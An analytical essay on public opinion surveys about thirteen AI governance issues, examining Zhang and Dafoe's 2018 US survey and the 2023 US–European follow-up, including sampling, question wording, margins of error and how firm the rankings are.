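# How the public rates the likelihood and importance of thirteen AI governance issues

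## The 2018 survey and its thirteen issues

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and international agreements meant to steer artificial intelligence (AI). It covers problems as different as discriminatory hiring software, self-driving trucks, forged videos and an arms race between two great powers. No government or company can give all of them equal attention, and surveys are one way to find out which ones ordinary people expect to matter and want managed.

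In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about thirteen AI governance issues. They asked how likely each issue was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues ran a follow-up in the United States and ten European countries in early 2023.

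### Why ask about thirteen issues at once

Zhang was a doctoral student at Yale at the time, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the work. In a later talk, Zhang gave two reasons for studying public opinion on AI. The first is that the people AI will affect deserve a hearing. The second is that voters have shaped policy on climate change and immigration, so their views may help predict how electoral politics will affect AI.

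Zhang and Dafoe's 2020 conference paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that most earlier polls on AI took up a single issue, such as lethal autonomous weapons, algorithmic fairness or facial recognition. A few covered a range of issues, among them a 2017 Eurobarometer survey of European Union residents. If one poll finds that 60 percent of people oppose lethal autonomous weapons and another finds that 50 percent distrust facial recognition, readers can't tell from the two figures which bothers people more. Zhang and Dafoe improved on the earlier polls by asking respondents the same questions about every issue, with the same answer scales, which makes it reasonable to compare the answers.

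Zhang and Dafoe first published the findings in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where they wrote that they had aimed for breadth over depth and called the findings "more suggestive than conclusive". They pre-registered nearly all of the analysis, filing their plan in a public archive before analyzing the data. Pre-registration stops researchers from trying one calculation after another until something looks significant, but it doesn't fix badly worded questions.

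### The sample and its weights

YouGov, a polling company, conducted the survey online between 6 and 14 June 2018. It draws respondents from a panel of people who signed up to take surveys, so they are not a random sample of the country. To compensate for this, YouGov uses a procedure called sample matching. LAPOP, the research project behind the AmericasBarometer surveys, describes it as a way to select "representative" samples (the quotation marks are LAPOP's) from pools of people who were not randomly chosen.

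According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov first built a sampling frame, a set of records representing the adult population, from the 2016 American Community Survey (a large yearly Census Bureau survey). It then interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to the frame on gender, age, race and education, which left a final sample of 2,000.

YouGov's explanation of matching starts from a true random sample, which gives unbiased estimates because a person's chance of selection is unrelated to their characteristics. Matching replaces each member of such a sample with a similar person from the panel. This works to the extent that the two people also think alike, and YouGov cannot match on some traits at all. In describing the method for a later study, YouGov (2026) notes that it could not match on computer use because every panelist has some experience with computers.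 This hardly matters for most political polls, but it is a weakness in a survey about AI because adults who avoid computers may well see the technology differently.

Weighting corrects some of the imbalance that remains after matching. It means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If young men made up 8 percent of adults but only 4 percent of a sample, each young man's answers would count double. YouGov did this in two rounds:

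1. It used a statistical model to estimate, from age, gender, race, years of education and region, how strongly each person's profile resembled the frame. It sorted people into ten groups by that estimate and adjusted the groups to their proper sizes.
2. It adjusted the weights again to fit the 2016 presidential vote and the population's mix of gender, age, race and education.

Weighting changed the results little. Among people who rated AI for diagnosing disease, 57.0 percent called the issue very important before weighting and 55.6 percent after. No other issue's share of "very important" answers changed by more.

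### Five issues per person and the margin of error

Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent five of the thirteen issues, chosen at random and shown one at a time in random order. Asking three questions about every issue would have meant 39 questions, in a survey that also covered global risks, trust in institutions and US–China relations. The survey collected 10,000 sets of ratings, an average of about 769 per issue, with a range of 738 to 807.

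Each respondent rated only five of the thirteen issues and did not rank them, so a respondent could rate all five very important. Any ranking of the thirteen comes from comparing the average ratings of groups that only partly overlap, with roughly 256 raters in common for any two issues.

The smaller groups also make the results less precise. The margin of error is the range around an estimate that reflects chance in who ended up in the sample. At the 95 percent level, if pollsters repeated a survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true population figure. For a percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is

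1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error for an even split among all 2,000 respondents is 2.2 percentage points either way. For the 769 or so who rated a given issue, it is 3.5 points. An issue's average likelihood rating has a margin of about 2 points, and its average importance rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, has a margin of about 0.05. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat. The margin for the difference between two issues is wider still, because both averages have sampling error.

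According to a HuffPost methodology note on YouGov polls, many readers don't realize that a poll's margin of error leaves out the effects of question wording and misreporting by respondents, among other errors. In this survey, wording is probably the larger concern.

### What respondents read

Respondents read a heading and a short description for each issue. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces the full text. The short names below come from Zhang and Dafoe's charts.

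| Issue | The description in brief | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | AI may choose staff more fairly than people do, but biased data can make it discriminate, and users may not understand its choices | 760 |
| Criminal justice bias | The same concerns about AI in sentencing and parole | 778 |
| Disease diagnosis | AI must catch real illness without false alarms, and its reasoning may be opaque | 767 |
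| Data privacy | Developers may train AI on medical, financial and social media data without protecting privacy | 807 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Self-driving cars and trucks may endanger passengers and other road users | 796 |
| Digital manipulation | Governments, groups and individuals use AI to spread false or harmful stories, audio and video | 741 |
| Cyber attacks | AI could help attackers steal data, shut down power grids or hospital networks, and send more targeted phishing messages | 745 |
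| Surveillance | AI could help governments, companies and employers watch people | 784 |
| US–China arms race | The two countries may rush out military AI that they cannot control, with a risk of nuclear escalation | 766 |
| Value alignment | AI that acts without human input could unintentionally violate its users' values, for example by injuring people | 783 |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban robots that attack without human control: they could spare soldiers, but terrorists could get them cheaply | 757 |
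| Technological unemployment | Guarantee a good living standard to people who lose jobs to automation, which may take over most work | 738 |
| Critical AI systems failure | Failures of AI in the military or in infrastructure could kill at least a tenth of humanity | 778 |

Respondents answered three questions after each description. The first asked how likely it was that, in the next 10 years, "this AI governance challenge will impact large numbers of people in the U.S." The second replaced "in the U.S." with "around the world". The third asked "how important is it for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" the challenge, again over the next 10 years.

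For the two likelihood questions respondents picked one of seven bands. To calculate averages, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each band with its midpoint.

| Answer | Range | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 5% | 2.5% |
| Unlikely | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 20–40% | 30% |
| Equally likely as unlikely | 40–60% | 50% |
| Somewhat likely | 60–80% | 70% |
| Likely | 80–95% | 87.5% |
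| Very likely | above 95% | 97.5% |

The importance answers were "not at all important" (0), "not too important" (1), "somewhat important" (2) and "very important" (3).

Respondents could also answer "I don't know", and between 10 and 17 percent did so, depending on the issue and the question. Zhang and Dafoe kept these people in the averages by assigning them the overall mean, a defensible convention that pulls the thirteen averages toward one another. For surveillance in the United States, the average likelihood is 70.3 percent among people who gave an estimate, but the published figure is 69.0. For autonomous weapons, the average rises from 53.6 to 54.7. This narrows the gap between the two issues from almost 17 points to about 14.

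### What the wording does

The questions were the same for every issue, but the descriptions differed. Zhang said in her talk that framing and wording change the answers to many survey questions. In the same survey, she and Dafoe tested this for one statement, that AI "is a technology that requires careful management." Some respondents saw the statement about AI, some about robots, and some about both, and agreement barely differed. Zhang and Dafoe ran no such test on the thirteen descriptions, so we can identify places where the wording might have affected the ratings, but nobody knows by how much.

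In five of the headings, the goal is to "prevent" something, such as AI cyber attacks. Two others name a policy: banning lethal autonomous weapons, and guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation. It is fairly clear what it means for cyber attacks to affect large numbers of people. When the "challenge" is a ban, it is much less clear whether respondents are forecasting the use of the weapons or the effects of prohibiting them. The importance question has a related problem. Someone who thinks autonomous weapons need very careful management but opposes a ban has no obvious right answer to give, and neither does someone who dreads mass unemployment but objects to a government guarantee.

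The word "impact" also covers both good and bad effects. A respondent who expected AI to diagnose cancer accurately in millions of patients could reasonably have called a large impact very likely, and the data would not distinguish that answer from the answer of someone who feared harm.

Only three descriptions mention a possible benefit of the technology. The hiring and criminal justice items mention less biased decisions, and the weapons item mentions fewer human combatants. The item on self-driving vehicles mentions no benefit, though their makers commonly promise fewer crashes. The benefit in the criminal justice item is a mistake. After describing sentencing and parole, the item cites AI's potential for "less biased hiring decisions", apparently left over from the item before it, so the 778 people assigned this issue read about a benefit in the wrong field.

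The descriptions differ in how settled they make a problem sound. Digital manipulation is described as already happening, while seven other items use the phrase "some worry", which invites the reader to wonder whether the worry is justified. The descriptions also differ in length. The one for the arms race is about 90 words, more than twice as long as the one for autonomous vehicles, and it mentions surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations, which each have their own item.

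The items differ most in scale. The value alignment item mentions AI "physically harming people" without giving a number. The item on critical AI systems failure describes the death of "10 percent or more of all humans", but respondents rated it slightly less important. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people discounted the catastrophe because they thought it improbable, and that the importance ratings in general therefore give less weight to low-probability risks. That is plausible, but the two items differ in much besides probability. Some respondents may have found the idea of a software failure killing a tenth of humanity too far-fetched to take seriously. Others may have overlooked the number and imagined a much smaller failure, such as a blackout.

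### Why nobody can score the forecasts

The likelihood ratings are forecasts for the ten years ending in June 2028, when it might be possible to check them. The usual way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 percent gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

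Nobody will be able to determine the outcome for every issue, because the survey did not define "large numbers of people", which could mean ten thousand or fifty million, or specify what counts as an impact. The answer may be obvious for some issues on any sensible reading, but it won't be for hiring bias, since a rejected applicant seldom learns whether software was to blame. The item on critical failures does contain a number, but the question that follows it still uses the phrase "large numbers", so a respondent who foresaw a deadly failure far short of that threshold could still have answered "very likely".

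Another reason not to read the percentages as literal probabilities comes from the 15 global risks that respondents rated on the same seven-band scale. Each risk was defined as an event that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe calculated that the average answers implied about eight such events within ten years. They suggested that people may have centered their answers on the middle of the scale, the 40–60 percent band, and warned against taking those likelihoods literally. Their warning was about the global risks, but it applies equally to the thirteen AI issues, because a habit of answering near the middle would distort the level of every rating, though it would affect the order of the issues less.

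## How Americans rated the issues in 2018

On average, Americans rated the likelihood of each of the thirteen issues above 50 percent and its importance between "somewhat important" (2) and "very important" (3). The same respondents had only low to moderate trust in the companies and governments that would have to manage these issues. The table lists the averages from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* in order of likelihood. An equals sign marks a tie.

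| Issue | Likelihood in the US | Rank | Importance (0–3) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69.0% | 1 | 2.56 | 4= |
| Digital manipulation | 68.6% | 2 | 2.53 | 8= |
| Data privacy | 66.9% | 3 | 2.62 | 1 |
| Cyber attacks | 66.2% | 4 | 2.59 | 2 |
| Technological unemployment | 62.3% | 5 | 2.50 | 12 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 61.8% | 6 | 2.56 | 4= |
| Disease diagnosis | 60.4% | 7= | 2.52 | 10= |
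| Value alignment | 60.4% | 7= | 2.55 | 6 |
| US–China arms race | 60.3% | 9 | 2.52 | 10= |
| Hiring bias | 59.8% | 10 | 2.54 | 7 |
| Criminal justice bias | 55.6% | 11 | 2.53 | 8= |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55.2% | 12 | 2.47 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | 54.7% | 13 | 2.58 | 3 |

### One average worked through

The answers about data privacy, which 807 people rated, illustrate how the average is calculated. The shares below are the weighted percentages published by the Center for the Governance of AI.

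| Answer | Share of raters | Midpoint | Share × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 2.75 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Unlikely | 4.53 | 12.5 | 56.6 |
| Somewhat unlikely | 7.52 | 30 | 225.6 |
| Equally likely as unlikely | 16.10 | 50 | 805.0 |
| Somewhat likely | 18.81 | 70 | 1,316.7 |
| Likely | 17.00 | 87.5 | 1,487.5 |
| Very likely | 20.59 | 97.5 | 2,007.5 |
| Total | 87.30 | | 5,905.8 |

People who gave an estimate averaged 67.65 percent (5,905.8 ÷ 87.30). The other 12.7 percent of respondents, who said "I don't know" or skipped the question, are assigned the overall mean of about 61.6 percent, so the published figure is 0.873 × 67.65 + 0.127 × 61.6, or 66.9 percent.

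The importance rating works the same way. Of all raters, 63.65 percent answered "very important", 17.65 percent "somewhat important", 4.76 percent "not too important" and 1.71 percent "not at all important":

(63.65 × 3 + 17.65 × 2 + 4.76 × 1 + 1.71 × 0) / 87.77 = 2.63

Assigning people without an opinion the overall mean of about 2.54 lowers this figure to the published 2.62. Leaving them out raises the rated likelihood of digital manipulation to about 70 percent, level with surveillance.

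### Likely issues and important issues

Americans rated data privacy and cyber attacks near the top for both likelihood and importance, and critical AI systems failure near the bottom for both. The two rankings differed considerably on other issues. Digital manipulation ranked second on likelihood but joint eighth on importance, and technological unemployment ranked fifth on likelihood but twelfth on importance. Americans thought autonomous weapons were the least likely of the thirteen issues to affect large numbers of people in the US, but rated only data privacy and cyber attacks as more important.

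Zhang and Dafoe sorted the issues into three groups, mainly by likelihood:

- Surveillance, digital manipulation, data privacy and cyber attacks are the most likely, and also important.
- Autonomous vehicles, value alignment, hiring bias, the arms race, disease diagnosis and technological unemployment are about 7 points less likely and marginally less important.
- Criminal justice bias and critical AI systems failure are another 5 points less likely.

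They did not assign autonomous weapons to a group. Americans rated this issue about as likely as criminal justice bias but about as important as cyber attacks.

The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* ranks surveillance, digital manipulation, cyber attacks and data privacy as the top four issues for the world as a whole. According to a footnote, the ranking gives equal weight to likelihood and importance. Multiplying average likelihood by average importance gives the same order, with surveillance scoring 0.71 × 2.56 = 1.82. But this order mostly reflects likelihood, which varies more between issues than importance does. In the US figures, the highest likelihood is 26 percent above the lowest, while the highest importance score is only 6 percent above the lowest. Multiplying the US averages puts digital manipulation third, despite its middling importance score, and autonomous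 weapons eleventh.

Zhang and Dafoe say the media were covering all four issues widely at the time. Mark Zuckerberg had testified to Congress in April 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy at the center of a scandal over Facebook users' data, and the consultancy announced its closure five weeks before the survey began. In an interview about the newly published survey, Zhang said that people's concern about data privacy and digital manipulation didn't surprise her, given the news. She also said that respondents in earlier pilot surveys had picked out the same four issues. If those pilots came before the scandal, that would be evidence that the concern wasn't just a passing reaction to it, but she didn't give their dates. The analysis also doesn't measure how closely people followed the news, so the influence of media coverage is a reasonable but untested guess.

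### At home and around the world

Respondents rated every issue except autonomous vehicles as more likely worldwide than in the United States. The differences are statistically significant for all issues except autonomous vehicles and data privacy, by the strict threshold Zhang and Dafoe used to account for running thirteen tests. Most of the differences are small, between 2 and 4 points.

Respondents put the likelihood of an impact from autonomous weapons at 54.7 percent for the United States and 62.3 percent for the world, a gap of 7.6 points with a margin of error of about 1.6. The issue ranks last for the United States and about ninth for the world. The share of raters who called an impact "likely" or "very likely" was 22 percent for the United States and 31 percent for the world. Many Americans were probably picturing wars in other countries, though the survey didn't ask. This may also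 explain part of the high importance score, because the importance question did not mention the United States. A respondent could consistently expect few effects at home and still want governments to manage the weapons carefully.

### How firm the ranks are

The gap between the highest and lowest importance scores is only 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 3. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the margin for the difference between two scores is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07.

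Data privacy, the highest-rated issue, scored 0.15 higher than critical AI systems failure, the lowest-rated. The margin of error is 0.07, so the plausible range for the difference is 0.08 to 0.22. Data privacy almost certainly scored higher in the population too, even if weighting widened the margin of error by a third. Data privacy scored 0.03 higher than cyber attacks, the second-highest issue, with a plausible range of −0.04 to 0.10, so their true order could easily be the reverse.

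The ranks in the middle of the table mean very little. Nine issues, from autonomous weapons at 2.58 down to disease diagnosis and the arms race at 2.52, lie within 0.06 of one another, and no two of them differ by more than the margin of error. Autonomous weapons rank third and digital manipulation joint eighth, for example, but the gap between them is only 0.05 and could be chance.

The differences between issues are much clearer in the likelihood ratings. The margin of error for a difference between two issues is just under 3 points, and digital manipulation leads autonomous weapons by 14. The list also has two clear breaks, one of 3.9 points between cyber attacks and technological unemployment and one of 4.2 points between hiring bias and criminal justice bias. These breaks divide the list into three sets, and the issues within each set are too close to rank with any confidence. Zhang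 and Dafoe's grouping is therefore a better guide than a numbered ranking.

Thirteen issues make 78 possible pairs, and if all the true scores were equal, about four pairs would still differ by more than the margin. A reader who looks for surprising pairs is therefore likely to find some that differ only by chance. The gap between data privacy and critical failure is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation).

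### Why a catastrophe came last on importance

Critical AI systems failure, the item about the possible death of a tenth of humanity, has the lowest importance score, 0.08 below value alignment. That gap barely exceeds the margin of error. The result needs explaining because one would expect such a catastrophe to score far above the other issues.

The rating scale partly explains this. Almost 64 percent of the people who rated data privacy called it very important, the highest rating available, so respondents who felt that way could not show that they considered mass death even more important. This can explain why the catastrophe did not rank above the other issues, but not why it ranked last.

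Respondents didn't rate critical failure as very unlikely, which is a problem for Zhang and Dafoe's explanation that people discounted it as improbable. Its average likelihood was 55.2 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for data privacy violations, and more than one in five of the people who rated it put the chance at 80 percent or higher. If people had simply multiplied severity by likelihood, critical failure would have needed to seem only about a fifth worse than privacy violations to rank above them.

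Zhang and Dafoe could reply that people tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, which inflated the stated percentages. If many people privately thought the chance was tiny, heavy discounting makes sense again. But that explanation depends on beliefs the survey didn't record.

The other issues also give little support to the idea that people discount unlikely problems. If people did, importance should rise with likelihood across the thirteen issues, but the two are only loosely related. The correlation between the US averages is about 0.4 (1 would be a perfect match), and it drops below 0.3 without critical failure. Autonomous weapons are the clearest exception to the expected pattern.

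The survey's separate list of fifteen global risks provides another check, because respondents rated how bad each event would be *if it were to happen*. They gave the use of weapons of mass destruction the third-lowest likelihood, 49 percent, but the highest impact, 3.04 on a scale from 0 to 4. People can evidently separate severity from probability when the question is worded this way. The importance question had no such condition, so respondents may have rated issues as less important because they thought them unlikely. Zhang and Dafoe think this may have affected the global risk ratings as well, and mention the low impact score for failure to address climate change. That seems doubtful, since respondents gave climate failure a 56 percent likelihood, well above that of weapons of mass destruction.

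The Center for the Governance of AI has made the individual answers public, so a researcher could check whether people who thought critical failure unlikely also rated it less important than the other issues they saw. That pattern would fit Zhang and Dafoe's explanation, but it would fit equally well if some respondents found the scenario absurd and gave it low ratings on every question. Respondents also estimated likelihood first, which may have nudged them toward a matching importance rating. A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents to assume that the failure will happen, then compare their importance ratings with those of the other half.

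Discounting is a plausible guess for now. Zhang said in the interview that questions about such failures are "harder to ask". If the guess is right, it also creates a problem for the top four, because multiplying importance by likelihood would count likelihood twice.

### Age and computing background

Ratings of importance depended far more on who was answering than on which issue they were rating. According to Zhang and Dafoe, 85 percent of Americans aged 73 and over considered each issue very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38. The sample included only 176 people in the oldest group, and about 68 of them rated each issue, so the margin of error for any one issue is 8 or 9 points. The 45-point gap between the age groups is much too large to be due to chance.

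Zhang and Dafoe also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. People aged 73 and over rated importance 0.44 higher than those under 38, and people aged 54 to 72 rated it 0.35 higher. Both differences are more than twice the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated issues. People with a degree in computer science or engineering rated importance 0.35 lower than people without one. These coefficients strictly apply to hiring bias, the baseline issue in a model that lets differences between groups vary by issue, but Zhang and Dafoe's chart of the subgroups shows the same pattern for nearly all thirteen issues.

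Having "CS or programming experience" made almost no difference (−0.01). When the interviewer asked why experience and a degree should differ, Zhang had no good explanation except that experience was a lower bar, which 735 people met, while 195 had a degree. Only 222 of the 2,000 people surveyed reported programming experience, and 1,264 ticked none of the computing options, so the 735 must include nearly everyone who ticked any of them. Of these options, 501 people ticked a box for having taken at least one college course in computer science, and it isn't surprising that one course barely changes people's views on AI governance.

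Zhang and Dafoe suggest that these differences in concern could explain why older people are less supportive of developing AI and people with computing degrees are more supportive. Their regression on support for AI casts doubt on this explanation. Computing experience predicts greater support but not lower importance ratings, and a computing degree predicts almost no further support. The age differences don't fit well either. People aged 38 to 53 and people over 73 were less supportive than the youngest group by about the same amount, but the importance ratings of those aged 38 to 53 were only slightly higher than the youngest group's.

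### Harm from AI among fifteen global risks

Before seeing the thirteen issues, respondents each rated five of fifteen global risks. "Harmful consequences of AI" received an average likelihood of 45 percent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Natural disasters received 69 percent and large-scale cyber attacks 68 percent. The AI item also had the second-lowest impact score, 2.29 out of 4.

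Every one of the thirteen specific issues received a higher likelihood than this general one. Several differences between the questions help to explain that:

- Significant harm to a tenth of the world's population is a much higher bar than affecting "large numbers of people", for good or ill.
- The global risk item spoke of widespread harm to "humans, the economy, and the environment", which some respondents may have read as requiring all three.
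- It offered no examples, whereas the later items described particular ways in which AI could cause trouble.

The examples probably mattered a lot. Respondents gave critical AI systems failure a worldwide likelihood of 58 percent, 13 points more than harmful consequences of AI in general. But a failure that killed a tenth of humanity would itself be a harmful consequence of AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The vague phrase "large numbers" may explain some of this inconsistency. Similarly, people rated AI cyber attacks around the world at 69 percent and large-scale cyber attacks of every kind at 68. They seem to have responded to the words "cyber attack" and ignored the mention of AI.

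Zhang and Dafoe offer two explanations for the 45 percent. Most Americans may not see AI as a serious global risk, or they may see it as one but expect the danger to be more than ten years away. Twelve percent of respondents said that machines able to outperform the typical person at almost every economically relevant task would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction, which supports the second explanation. But the median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that such machines would exist within ten years, which weakens it, because the delay would have to come between their invention and the harm.

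The thirteen ratings are consistent with a simpler reading, that people expected AI surveillance, forged videos and job losses to affect a great many people by 2028 but didn't think of any of these as a global disaster.

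## The 2023 follow-up in the United States and Europe

When it published the 2018 results, the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) announced plans for larger surveys in Europe, China and other countries. The European part went ahead in early 2023. In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) describe a survey of 4,000 Americans and 9,350 people in ten European countries. They appear to have published results for only one question, whether AI requires careful management. More Americans agreed than in 2018, and they agreed more strongly, but this result doesn't show whether the ranking of the thirteen issues has changed.

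### Who took part

YouGov surveyed the Americans online between 17 January and 8 February 2023, using the same matching method as in 2018. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed the Europeans between 17 January and 28 February. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about seven weeks before the survey began. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 60 percent of Americans said they had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls.

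The American sample included 775 of the original 2,000 respondents (39 percent). Because the same people answered both surveys, changes in their answers can't come from differences between two samples. But people who stay on a survey panel for almost five years may not be typical of those who joined it.

The European countries were France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A third of the European respondents were British, so Dreksler and colleagues weighted the countries by population. They also dropped 1,150 Europeans who failed both attention checks.

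Two of the researchers changed jobs during the project. Dafoe joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Michael Horowitz took leave from the University of Pennsylvania to work at the US Department of Defense. According to the post, neither could veto the survey's contents or see the data before publication.

### Agreement that AI needs careful management

Respondents read the 2018 survey's statement that AI requires careful management and could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree or answer "I don't know". Zhang and Dafoe had adapted this question from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey.

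The table includes the earlier Eurobarometer results for robots alone, from Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. It also includes the latest Eurobarometer result, from the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025).

| Year | Respondents | Technology named | Agree | Totally agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | European Union | Robots | 91% | – |
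| 2014 | European Union | Robots | 89% | – |
| 2017 | European Union | Robots and AI | 88% | 53% |
| 2018 | United States | AI | 84% | 54% |
| 2018 | United States | All three wordings pooled | 83% | 52% |
| 2023 | United States | AI | 91% | 71% |
| 2023 | Ten European countries | AI | 92% | 68% |
| 2024 | European Union | Robots and AI | 84% | 51% |

### The rise in the United States

Dreksler and colleagues report that agreement in the United States rose from 83 percent in 2018 to 91 percent in 2023. The 2018 figure pools the three wordings that Zhang and Dafoe tested. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* puts the pooled figure at 82 percent. The two differ only because of rounding. About 82.6 percent agreed, which rounds to 83, but adding the rounded shares for "totally agree" (52) and "tend to agree" (30) gives 82.

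In 2018, 667 people read the statement about AI alone, the wording everyone read in 2023. Of these, 84.4 percent agreed, compared with 81.5 percent of those who read about AI and robots and 82.0 percent of those who read about robots. Among people who read the same wording, agreement therefore rose by about 6.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The share who totally agreed rose by about 17.5 points, not the reported 19, with a margin of about 4 points.

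The group that read about AI alone is the safer baseline. Pooling the groups is defensible because it triples the 2018 sample and Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant difference between the wordings, but with groups this small they could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points. The rise is too large to be chance with either baseline.

Most of the rise in agreement corresponds to a fall in "I don't know" answers, from 11 percent to about 6. Disagreement was already rare, at 4.5 percent in the 2018 group that read about AI alone, and AI Impacts lists it at 3 percent for 2023. Among Americans who gave an opinion, agreement rose only from 95 to 97 percent, but the share who totally agreed rose from 60 to roughly 75 percent.

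These surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of everything else that happened between June 2018 and January 2023. The question's context may also have affected the answers. In 2018, respondents rated five global risks and saw five examples of what AI could already do before reading the statement, while the 2023 survey generally randomized the order of its questions.

### Conflicting evidence from Europe

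For Europe, Dreksler and colleagues compare their results with the 2017 Eurobarometer. The share of people who agreed was 4 points higher in 2023, and the share who totally agreed was 15 points higher. This comparison is weaker than the American one because the 2017 statement was about "robots and artificial intelligence" and because, as Innovators Magazine reported, interviewers asked the questions face to face in all 28 countries that were then EU members.

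The choice of ten countries makes little difference. The Center for the Governance of AI has published the 2017 answers by country. Weighting the same ten roughly by population gives 89 percent agreeing, including 54 percent who totally agree, which is almost the same as for the whole EU.

The Eurobarometer results from April and May 2024 are a bigger problem. The survey repeated the 2017 wording with 26,415 people in the 27 EU member states. Agreement fell from 88 to 84 percent, and disagreement rose from 7 to 12 percent. Agreement fell in 20 countries, including Romania, where it dropped from 75 to 67 percent. Britain's departure from the EU explains very little of the decline, because 91 percent of Britons agreed in 2017 and removing them lowers that year's average by less than half a point.

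So did Europeans become more convinced that AI needs careful management, or less? Concern may have peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then subsided. Differences in method could also account for much of the gap between 92 percent in 2023 and 84 percent in 2024:

- **Wording.** Europeans may feel more strongly about AI alone than about robots and AI together, though the corresponding difference among Americans in 2018 was only about 3 points.
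- **Education.** The European Commission found that people who had spent longer in full-time education were more likely to agree. The weights for the 2023 European sample adjust for age, gender and country size but not for education, so a well-educated online panel would push agreement up.
- **Attention checks.** If the 1,150 excluded Europeans had all picked answers at random, including them would have lowered agreement from 92 to about 86 percent. Dropping them was sensible, but the decision could matter more than the whole reported rise.

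The 15-point increase in total agreement is harder to dismiss because it is large. But total agreement in the 2024 Eurobarometer was 51 percent, slightly below the 2017 level. The evidence for a lasting rise is much stronger in the United States than in Europe.

### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster offers, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. The careful-management statement is especially easy to agree with because few people would want a powerful technology managed carelessly. It also doesn't specify who should manage the technology or how, so it can attract both people who want companies to test their own products and people who want the government to ban those products.

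This vagueness makes the result easy to overinterpret. The European Commission's press release *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 84 percent of Europeans think AI needs careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". The statement that respondents read did not mention privacy, transparency or the workplace.

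Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the question "invites consent". They reply that if the wording stays the same, an increase in agreement still points to a change in opinion. A simple model supports them. Suppose that 20 percent of people agree with anything, and that a share *t* of the rest agree because they believe the statement. Total agreement is then

0.20 + 0.80 × *t*

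For the American results, *t* would have to rise from 80.5 percent to about 88.8 percent. A constant tendency to agree therefore makes a real change look smaller and cannot create the appearance of one. If beliefs had not changed, the share of people who agree with any statement would have had to grow from 20 to 54 percent to produce the whole rise, which is implausible.

The reply is weaker for Europe, where both the wording and the interview method changed. It also applies only to the trend. The 91 percent does not measure the share of Americans who would support any particular law.

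Making people choose between two opposing statements can reduce agreement bias. AI Impacts lists an Ipsos poll from April 2023 that did this. Of about 1,000 Americans, 75 percent thought "unchecked development of AI" was the bigger risk, and 21 percent thought it was government regulation slowing development. The gap between 91 and 75 percent doesn't measure the bias, because the two questions differ in substance as well as format.

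### No published ratings of the thirteen issues

The April 2023 post promised a full report on which governance issues people knew about and which worried them most, and an analysis of how the recontacted respondents' views had changed. Neither appears to have been published. In January 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which Dreksler and Zhang co-wrote, still cited the preliminary post as its source for the survey. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a research overview published the same month, listed a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps.

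Nobody has documented a shift in the ranking of the thirteen issues since 2018, in the United States or in Europe, though the ranking may have changed. ChatGPT could easily have made people more worried about forged videos or lost jobs relative to self-driving cars, for example, but no published ratings from the 2023 survey show whether it did.

The careful-management result can't show whether Americans' views of individual issues changed, because the statement doesn't mention any particular issue. If Americans had raised every importance rating by 0.2, they would probably have agreed with the statement more strongly, but the ranking would be the same. Their agreement could also have risen if they had become much more worried about one issue and no more worried about the other twelve.

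The full report might not settle the matter either. Being aware of an issue, or worried about it, is different from thinking it likely or important to manage, which the 2018 survey measured. A person can know a lot about autonomous weapons and still expect them to have little effect at home. There is also no European ranking from 2018 for comparison.

### What a sound comparison would need

Pollsters would have to repeat the 2018 questions exactly, with the same descriptions, answer scales and treatment of "I don't know". They would even have to keep the mistaken phrase about hiring in the criminal justice item. Keeping the old wording is awkward where descriptions have aged. The one for digital manipulation gives "automated bots" as its example, and anyone writing it today would probably mention chatbots and AI-generated video. Giving a random half of respondents the old text and the other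 half a new one would show how much the new wording changes the answers.

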